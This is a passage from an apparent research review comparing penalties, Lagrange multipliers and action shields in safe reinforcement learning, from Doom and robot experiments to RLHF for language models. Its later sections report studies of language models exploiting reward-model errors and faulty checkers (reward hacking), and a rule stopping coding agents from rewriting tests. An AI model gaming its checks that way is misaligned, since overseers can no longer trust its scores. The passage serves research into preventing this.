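*HASARD* does include a fixed penalty. Its agents play six tasks in the video game Doom using only the images on the screen, and a careful enough agent can avoid every cost. Each method had five training runs of 500 million steps. The table gives average rewards for four of the tasks at the easiest level, with average costs in brackets. The budgets are approximate, judging by the costs at which the multipliers settled.

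| Task | Budget | No constraint | Fixed penalty of 1 | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry weapons without overloading | 50 | 9.7 (109) | 5.5 (3.7) | 7.5 (52) | 9.0 (50) |
| Collect health items, avoid poison | 5 | 50.8 (52) | 28.2 (6.8) | 36.4 (5.3) | 38.2 (4.9) |
| Hit moving targets, spare bystanders | 5 | 78.6 (41) | 68.7 (24) | 29.1 (5.6) | 43.3 (5.0) |
| Climb down a cave without falling | 50 | 243 (476) | 238 (0.7) | 147 (45) | 232 (44) |

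Results with the fixed penalty varied widely between tasks. In the cave, the agent earned more reward than with either multiplier and incurred almost no cost, but in the task with bystanders its cost was nearly five times the budget. When carrying weapons, the agent used less than a tenth of its budget and gave up reward that it could have earned safely.

A second set of runs used weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. In the cave, doubling the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the cost from 399, far over budget, to 2.3, far under it. In the poison task, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 reduced the reward from 18.3 to zero. Yet a weight of 2 was still too low to protect the bystanders, with a cost of 8.6. None of the four weights kept all six tasks within budget.

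These runs also show how unreliable small differences can be. The main comparison and the second set both used a weight of 1, but the reward for carrying weapons was 5.47 in one and 0.13 in the other.

The PID multiplier got more reward than the ordinary one on all six tasks, at a lower cost, which is a clearer advantage than *Saute RL* found. The Sauté RL method did much worse than in its own paper. In Doom, it exceeded the approximate cost budget on five of the six tasks, with a cost of 424 in the cave.

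The learning algorithm mattered as much as the safety method. All the results above used PPO. When the PID multiplier ran on TRPO, an older algorithm, its cost in the cave rose from 44 to 299. Training order also mattered. On the hardest version of the poison task, an agent that started with easier versions earned a reward of 18.8, while one that spent the same number of steps on the hardest version alone earned 6.7, with both staying within budget.

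### When one violation ends the episode

*HASARD* also has "hard" versions of its tasks, with a budget of zero and severe consequences for any violation. For example, touching lava ends the episode at once, and overloading makes the agent drop every weapon it has collected. These versions test how the softer methods behave when a single mistake does this much damage, but they don't test a shield, because nothing blocks the unsafe action.

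Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier or a fixed penalty mostly stopped attempting the tasks. With the multiplier, the reward was 0.15 or less on four of the six tasks and 1.15 on a fifth. Agents with the fixed penalty did little better, except that they still earned 5.2 for carrying weapons. An agent with no safety method earned 14.0 on that task with little overloading, because it learned to leave the heavy weapons behind. Overloading made it lose every weapon, which already reduced its reward enough to make overloading a bad choice.

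The cave was the exception. There the agent with the multiplier descended carefully, with a reward of 194 and a cost of 0.65. The agent with the fixed penalty leapt instead, with a reward of 37 and a cost of 10, much like the agent with no safety method. At a penalty weight of 1, a leap still scores 27, which is better than standing still, and training settled on it even though a careful descent would have scored far more. *HASARD* suggests starting with a loose budget and gradually tightening it to zero, but does not test this.

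### A penalty against a built-in limit on a power grid

An electricity grid has to keep its frequency close to a fixed value, such as 60 Hz in North America, as supply and demand change. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) simulated a small grid with three generators, three uncontrolled loads and three controllable power sources, such as batteries. A policy had to keep the generators' rotor angles within 0.1 radians of their normal values.

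Tabas and Zhang trained two policies with the same learning algorithm. One received a penalty proportional to the size of each violation, with a weight they tuned by hand. The other could only choose safe actions. To define these actions, they computed a region of states within which a simple linear controller can keep the system under any disturbance up to a known size. For each state in the region, they could then work out which actions keep the next state inside it.

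A formula converts the output of the policy's neural network, v, into one of these actions:

a = Kx + (‖v‖/g(v)) · v.

Here Kx is the linear controller's action, ‖v‖ is the size of the largest component of v, and g(v) is the factor by which the safe set, measured from Kx, must be scaled for its edge to pass through v. Suppose a battery's safe power runs from 0.2 below Kx to 0.6 above it. An output of 0.5 then adds 0.3 to Kx, and an output of −0.5 subtracts 0.1. Every output leads to a different safe action, so this method avoids the aliasing that projection causes.

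The penalised policy broke the limit early in training and later stayed within it, but broke it again in a test after training. The other policy, which faced the same disturbances from the same starting point, did not. Tabas and Zhang point out that training can cover only a limited number of disturbances, so staying within the limit at the end of training doesn't guarantee that a policy will do so afterwards.

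This test compares the two approaches directly, but it is small. Tabas and Zhang show example runs and don't report violation rates. They also compare the safe policy's operating cost only with that of the linear controller, which was higher, so we can't tell whether the safe policy had a higher operating cost than the one trained with a penalty. They gave the safe policy the grid's equations and the limits on the disturbances from the start. In principle, the disturbances can include errors in the equations if those errors have a known bound, but the test didn't include any.

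### Shielded and unshielded agents on a grid

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested probabilistic shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and a stricter one blocked those above 0.1%. In a second world, another character patrols the grid and the agent must not let it come too close. The shield there allowed no risk.

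With either shield, the agent beside the lava reached a high reward early and had only a few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. The difference was larger in the patrol world, where the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the patrol kept catching it. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over five runs for each setting.

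Both agents received the same penalty, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a shield to a penalty. It doesn't test whether a better penalty alone could have had the same effect. A penalty of 1 is low for matching a shield. If the agent discounts at 0.99 per step, a route that is ten steps longer reduces the value of the goal by almost 10%, so with a penalty of 1 the shorter route is worthwhile at any risk of lava below 4.8%. To rule out risks above 1%, as the looser shield does for each action, the penalty would have to be about 8.6.

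The shield also had a perfect model, because Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the code of the grid world, with the correct probability of slipping. This makes shields much easier to use in research, but nobody can generate a model of a real robot this way.

### A hypersonic vehicle with no rival

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) combines a shield with soft penalties in a single agent. The agent controls the throttle and angle of attack of a simulated aircraft flying at about 2,500 m/s. The shield enforces limits on heating, air pressure, load and Mach number. The penalties encourage the agent to return the aircraft to its normal altitude, speed and flight angle when it strays too far from them.

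Rastgoftar builds the shield by dividing the possible states into about 10,000 cells and removing the unsafe ones in repeated passes, as the drone shield's algorithm does. In the flight the paper presents, the aircraft starts at too steep an angle, recovers and stays within every hard limit.

This shows that the combination can work, but there is no unshielded aircraft or penalty-only agent to compare it with. The shield also uses the same equations as the simulated aircraft, though its model is still inexact because it tests each cell at only one point. With 10,000 cells covering four variables, each variable has only about ten values, so an action that is safe at the test point may be unsafe elsewhere in the cell.

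### Eighteen runs with a real robot

Only one of the shield tests used hardware. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot worked in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres and had to reach a place named in a written instruction.

In the policy, a large network interprets the instruction and passes a short summary to a small network, which also receives eleven distance readings from a laser scanner and picks the action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a program can search its inputs for regions where the network's actions satisfy the safety rules. One rule forbids the robot from driving forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm ahead. The search certified 77.1% of the possible inputs, allowing for a small rate of error, so the shield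 only has to check actions in the rest.

Corsi and colleagues ran the same policy with the shield on and off:

| | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Collided | 0% | 27.8% |

The 18 reported runs with the shield had no collisions. The percentages reported without it match 11 successes and 5 collisions in another 18 runs. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the same group would be about 4.5%. The shield therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is 0% to 18.5% with the shield and 9.7% to 53.5% without it.

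The shield prevented collisions without increasing the number of successes. Seven of the 18 shielded runs ended with neither a collision nor a success. In simulation, where collisions were rarer, the shield reduced success from 73.1% to 71.3% in one version of the indoor task and from 80.1% to 68.2% in another. The paper proves an upper limit on how much a shield can reduce reward, but for a 500-step episode with 22.9% of inputs uncertified, that limit is over 100 times the largest possible return.

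The comparison isolates the shield's effect well, because Corsi and colleagues changed nothing else and had trained the policy without the shield. But they trained it with a weak collision penalty. In the simulated indoor task, the agent loses 0.2 for a collision, which ends the episode, and 0.01 for each step. An agent that never finds its goal would lose about 1 point over 500 steps at the paper's discount factor of 0.99, so it would score higher by crashing early. A larger penalty might have prevented some of the collisions on the real robot.

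The shield still worked on hardware partly because it depended on so little of the simulator. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted, but the shield used only distances that the scanner measured directly. The robot also moved slowly enough that the shield only had to check a few centimetres ahead. In one run the position estimate was badly wrong, and the robot still avoided every obstacle.

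It could also fail when the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, because the software then records the maximum distance of 3 metres, which treats a sensor failure as open space. When obstacles are close on both sides, the rules forbid all three of the robot's possible actions (turning left, turning right and driving forward).

### The results together

| Test | Violations in training | Violations after training | Reward | Knowledge required | Did the test model differ from the training model? |
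|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues: multiplier and CPO | Both learn from violations | Multiplier matched or beat CPO overall | Multiplier matched or beat CPO overall | Cost signal and budget | No |
| *HASARD*, soft: fixed penalty and multipliers | All learn from violations | Penalty far over or under budget; PID close to budget | PID beat the ordinary multiplier on all tasks; penalty varied | Cost signal, with a weight or a budget | No |
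| *HASARD*, hard: fixed penalty and multiplier | Both learn from violations | Few on most tasks | Near zero on most tasks | The same | No |
| Tabas and Zhang: penalty and built-in limit | Penalty: early violations; limit: none | Penalty: some; limit: none | Not compared | Limit: grid equations and disturbance bounds | No |
| Pranger and Könighofer: penalty with and without shield | Few with shield; continuing without | Not reported separately | Higher or faster with shield | Shield: complete model of the grid world | No |
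| Rastgoftar: shield with penalties | No rival | None in one flight | No rival | Equations of the aircraft | No |
| Corsi and colleagues: same policy with and without shield | Not tested; shield added later | 0% with shield; 27.8% without | Same success rate | Shield: distance sensor and list of forbidden moves | Yes, real robot |

### Who had the right model?

In the power-grid test and both MiniGridSafe tasks, the protected agent started with a correct model of the dangers, while the penalised agent had to discover them by trial. This partly explains the difference in their training violations. A designer with a correct model could also train the penalised agent inside it first, where violations harm nobody, and use the model to calculate a large enough penalty. None of these tests included either step. The built-in limit would probably still do better against rare disturbances, because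 it doesn't depend on the agent having encountered them in training.

The penalties were also weak baselines. *HASARD* tried four weights, but its main comparison used one that it calls arbitrary. Tabas and Zhang tuned theirs by hand, and the two MiniGridSafe tasks used a single value. The tests best support a narrower criticism of fixed penalties, that the same weight can be far too high for one task and too low for another.

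Even fewer tests use a wrong model. The hardware tests by As and colleagues compared constrained methods with one another and included no shield. The slippery-grid test by Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues compared a shielded agent with an unshielded one. The unshielded agent reached unsafe states about fifty times as often, but the shield in that test could relearn its model.

In the ledge example, suppose one robot has a penalty of 100 per fall, and another instead has a shield that blocks any step with a fall chance above 2%. Each robot's designer can use either the simulator's estimate of the fall risk or the true risk.

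| Fall chance in the model | Robot with the penalty | Robot with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, from the simulator | Takes the ledge, falls on 10% of real trips | Takes the ledge, falls on 10% of real trips |
| 0.10, the true value | Takes the long route, never falls | Takes the long route, never falls |

The shield and the penalty give identical results whenever they use the same model. If only one of them uses the true value, that one prevents every fall and the other prevents none.

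## Do the same choices arise in training language models?

Developers who train large language models with reinforcement learning also have to choose between penalties, constraints and blocked actions. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The transition adds the token to the text. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, point out that this transition is deterministic. Training can therefore compute every next state exactly, without an error like the ledge simulator's overstated grip.

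In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the error lies in the reward rather than in a simulator. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model predicts what people want imperfectly, the language model can exploit its errors, much as a robot's policy exploits a simulator's. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes this to uncertainty in the reward and to distribution shift, in which training moves the language model towards responses unlike those people compared.

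The correspondence has limits. Anyone can check whether a robot has fallen, but people often disagree about whether a response is harmful. If a language model uses tools such as a web browser, the next state also includes the tool's output, so the transitions become uncertain too.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

The usual protection is a soft penalty on the distance between the policy and the model that training started from. Training maximises

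R̂(π) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where R̂(π) is the average score from the reward model, π₀ is the starting model and β is the penalty weight. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which CPO uses to limit the size of each update. For a given prompt, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

summed over all possible responses y. Suppose the starting model gives a particular response 4% of the time and the trained model always gives it. The divergence is log 25, or about 3.2. If the starting model gave the response only once in a million times, the divergence would be 13.8. At β = 0.1, the first change costs 0.32 points of reward and the second 1.38.

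According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. It doesn't measure harm, so it is small for a harmful response that the starting model often gives and large for an excellent response that the starting model rarely gives. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes β act like a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on divergence.

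A small divergence can still allow a large error, because the divergence depends on probabilities and not on the size of the reward. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's responses gets a score 1,000 too high. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 1, with a divergence of only 0.006. If instead one response in a trillion gets a score a million too high, a policy that gives it one time in a million also raises its average score by about 1, with a divergence of only 0.000013.

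Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average score you like with a divergence from that model as close to zero as you like. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows. If errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail, the policy's true quality can stay about the same as the starting model's. A hard cap on the divergence doesn't exclude such policies either.

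Errors with lighter tails are much less dangerous. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.006 can raise the average error by at most 0.11. Kwa and colleagues also prove that training with the penalty can produce good results if the errors are light-tailed and independent of a response's true quality. They tested two open reward models, whose scores were mostly consistent with light tails. However, they think the errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice, and warn that future reward models could have heavier tails. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents the particular failure that heavy tails cause.

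### A separate budget for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made harm a constraint in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each one as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and labels. The cost model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

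Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones even more easily than a robot's safe episodes can offset its unsafe ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 15 average −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero.

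Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the test prompts. Each round also used new human labels, and later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

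The multiplier can't correct errors in the cost model. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds misclassified the safety of about 14% of test responses. Even the crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.53% of the time.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put limits on the rewards themselves. They combined two rewards, each measuring a different aspect of a reply in a conversation. Raising either reward improved the replies up to a level they call the proxy point and made them worse beyond it. Their most successful method holds each reward at its proxy point and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model. If a reward exceeds its proxy point, its multiplier can become negative, which penalizes further increases.

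The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The constrained method did better than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and its results were more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the limits 10% too high or too low gave worse results. To find the proxy points, a designer needs some access to the true measure of quality. The experiments used an average of other automatic measures in its place.

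More recent papers build on these methods. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also limits the average cost and notes that Safe RLHF needs a lot of memory and computation because it trains three models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares its method with several others, including a version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method that uses a single reward model based on a language model.

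*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. It also describes two successors to Safe RLHF that do more than limit the average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs.

Some of the newest experiments still use very small models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the released reward and cost models from Safe RLHF to train a language model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the one Dai and colleagues trained. Results at that scale are weak evidence about current frontier models.

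### When a policy exploits a faulty checker

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the program. A response usually gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that the damage from an error depends more on whether the policy can exploit it than on how often it occurs.

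Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Right answers still earn more, but by 0.7 instead of 1. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%.

Random errors do more harm when training also includes a divergence penalty, because they shrink the differences in reward but not the penalty. If they shrink those differences to 70% of their true size, maximising 0.7R − β · KL gives the same policy as maximising R − (β/0.7) · KL, so the penalty is effectively 43% larger. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors can lower final accuracy when training includes this penalty.

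A policy can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added flaws to an accurate checker for arithmetic problems and trained two language models with it. The table gives the share of test problems each model answered correctly.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
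| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a feature that fits correct working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a feature that goes with poor working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the last checker, the models learned a bad method for solving the problems because the feature was part of that method. A checker's error rate before training poorly predicts such failures. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, limiting it to one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors before training but the trained models did worse.

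The harm also depends on how reliably a flaw works. When the flaw in the last row worked only 80% of the time, it delayed training substantially but no longer caused a complete collapse. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with the accurate checker. A likely reason is that these models can learn to solve about 90% of the problems, so genuine attempts eventually get more reward on average than exploiting a flaw that works half the time. On a task where genuine attempts rarely succeed, such a flaw could still be worth exploiting. The flaws that had only held back progress also became less harmful as they worked less often.

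To exploit a flaw in the checker, the policy must also be able to produce the responses that the checker wrongly accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using other language models as judges. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind of faulty response and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of the two rates the flaw's exposure.

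Each training step used 256 responses. If the model produces one kind of faulty response 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of them, the model is rewarded for that flaw about six times per step. For a flaw that the model produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time, the average is only 0.7 rewards per step.

The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Testing the judge alone would therefore often have misidentified the flaw the model would exploit first. Exposure did not predict what happened later, when a flaw that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first one.

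All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The learning algorithm compares eight responses to the same problem, so a rewarded response counts for more when most of the others fail. An accepted faulty response to a hard problem had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as one to an easy problem.

A divergence penalty gives little protection against flaws that the policy can easily reach, because the penalty is small for responses that the starting model already gives fairly often. Lyu and colleagues used no such penalty, so their runs don't test this. They also had to teach the model the faulty responses first, since it produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses on its own. Without this teaching, it didn't exploit any flaws in 300 training steps.

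Occasionally using an accurate checker can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, it mostly fixed the flaws that had held back progress, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. Retraining a faulty judge can also help, but may leave other flaws. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining prevented every collapse caused by wrongly accepted answers, yet a new search found responses that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

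### Limits on tools and permissions

The nearest thing to a shield for a language-model agent is a limit on its tools and permissions. Before a tool runs, a program can check which files the request would change or how much money it would spend, and block it if it breaks a rule. For example, a rule can stop a coding agent from rewriting the tests that score it. Harm in open-ended text is much harder to prevent with a rule on actions, because each action only adds a token, while the harm depends on the whole response, the question and the reader. The same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger someone else. Checking for this kind of harm usually takes another learned model, which makes errors of its own.
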